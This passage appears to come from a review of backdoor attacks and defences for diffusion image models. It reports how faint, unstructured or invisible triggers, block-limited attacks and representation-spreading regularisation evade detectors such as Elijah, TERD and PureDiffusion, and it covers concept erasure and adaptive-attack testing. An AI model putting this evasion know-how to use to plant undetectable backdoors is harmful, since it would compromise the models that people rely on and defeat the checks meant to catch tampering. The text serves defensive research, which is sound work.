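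### Triggers that detectors can't reconstruct

Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion all begin by reconstructing the trigger. In *UIBDiffusion*, Han, Zhao and colleagues used a faint, unstructured trigger that they expected to be hard to reconstruct. Elijah detected none of their backdoored models at poison rates from 5% to 90%, and the attack success rate was still 100% after Elijah's repair.

Elijah's repair also worsened the images generated from clean noise. Their FID rose by 5 to 15 points at poison rates of 20% and above, but hardly changed at the two lower rates. Han and colleagues attribute this to Elijah training the model against the wrong trigger. A defender who relies on a poorly reconstructed trigger can end up with a worse model that still has its backdoor. In the same tests, Elijah reduced the success rates of BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion to zero, so it did work on the attacks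 it was built for.

TERD did no better and flagged none of the triggered noise. Some errors would remain even if TERD reconstructed the trigger perfectly. Han and colleagues give the trigger's length on CIFAR-10 images as 1.8. If a trigger of that length is added to standard Gaussian noise, TERD's rule would misclassify about 18% of inputs. If the 1.8 refers to pixel values from 0 to 1, the length doubles on the model's own scale and the error falls to about 4%. Checking a model is easier than checking a single input because the defender can average over as many noise samples as they like.

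Truong and Le, who wrote *TooBad*, also developed PureDiffusion, so they are reporting the failure of their own defence. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each detector caught.

| Detector | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad, trigger not kept invisible | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | 14.8% | 0% | 10.2% | 0% |
| TERD | 86.2% | 0% | 76.7% | 0% |
| PureDiffusion | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

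The third column helps identify the assumption that failed. PureDiffusion detected every backdoored model when TooBad's trigger didn't have to be invisible. All three detectors assume that a trigger is large or structured enough for an optimiser to find, and they miss the backdoor completely when the trigger is neither.

*TooBad* also reports each detector's overall accuracy, but these figures may be unreliable. Accuracy is 0% when a detector caught no backdoors, which would mean it also misjudged every clean model. Yet Elijah's accuracy on VillanDiffusion is higher than its detection rate, which is only possible if it recognised some clean models. The detection rates are easier to believe, but the paper's main text doesn't say how many models they cover.

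The two papers also disagree about how well the UIBDiffusion backdoor works. Han and colleagues report a success rate of 100% with 5% of the training data poisoned, while *TooBad* reports 16% at that poison rate and 74% at 10%. If the backdoor rarely worked in the models that the detectors in the table examined, their failure to detect it is less serious. This caveat doesn't apply to *TooBad*'s own backdoor, which succeeded 98% of the time at a poison rate of 5% and 68% of the time at 0.2%.

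At a poison rate of 0.2%, about 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned. So few may be hard to find for a defence that looks for the poisoned images instead of the trigger. CopyrightShield, which searches training data to counter a different attack, missed many poisoned images even at a far higher poison rate.

*TooBad* tests only detection. None of the three papers on hidden triggers, including *TooBad*, tests Diff-Cleanse. Such a test would be useful because a hidden trigger still makes the model's outputs alike, but it is unclear whether Diff-Cleanse's search could find such a faint pattern.

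### Concept erasure and evenly spread representations

Defenders of text-to-image models often rely on concept erasure. T2IShield uses it to remove a trigger, but a defender who can't find the trigger might try to erase the target instead, such as a particular person's face. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that a planted link between a trigger and a concept can survive this. Erasure methods mostly work on the concept's ordinary name, which is enough only if the model has no other route to the concept, and a backdoor provides one. A defender should therefore check for the target using more than the erased words, although without the trigger they can't be sure they have checked the right ones.

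*BadBlocks* (2025) reports evading attention-based detectors with an attack that alters only some blocks of the U-Net. These detectors rely on the faulty assumption that a backdoor must leave a visible mark on the attention maps. The SKD-CAG experiments had already cast doubt on that assumption.

*BadRSSD* (2026) plants a backdoor while using a regularisation term to keep the model's internal representations evenly spread. Many detectors look for representations that cluster together or lie far from the rest. An attacker who controls training can remove these signs, so normal-looking representations are weak evidence that a model is clean.

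Even when the representations are evenly spread, a triggered input must still lead to a different image, so some internal value must change when the trigger is added. Defences that compare the same input with and without a suspected trigger, as NaviT2I and UNMASK do for single tokens, measure this change directly. They should be harder to fool by spreading the representations out, but they need something specific to remove, which a trigger without a fixed token doesn't provide.

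### Which of these attacks were adaptive

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. The invisible trigger of Li and colleagues was not adaptive by this standard, because they designed it to fool people, but it also defeated the defences. In some ways this is worse for the defences than failing against an adaptive attack, because an attacker who had never heard of Elijah would have beaten it with this trigger.

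UIBDiffusion is harder to classify, because Han and colleagues chose a kind of trigger they thought would be hard to reconstruct but did not optimise it against Elijah or TERD. *TooBad* goes further, adding its limits on visibility because existing defences could detect its first triggers. But neither attack is trained directly against a detector's score, so neither shows how well a detector would work against the strongest attacker.

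Several papers, including Elijah, Diff-Cleanse, NaviT2I, TNC-Defense and UNMASK, test their own defences against simulated adaptive attackers. These attackers usually failed or ruined the model. But such tests cover only the attacks that the defenders thought of, and Elijah passed its own test but then missed every hidden trigger.

The papers introducing Spatial Attention Unlearning, SKD-CAG and DiSP don't test them against adaptive or hidden-trigger attacks, and BackdoorDM doesn't include them. The first two require a known trigger, so they can't start if the trigger is hidden. DiSP doesn't need to know the trigger, but it must mask enough of it. Its success against a faint picture blended over the whole image is encouraging, though nobody designed that trigger to survive DiSP.
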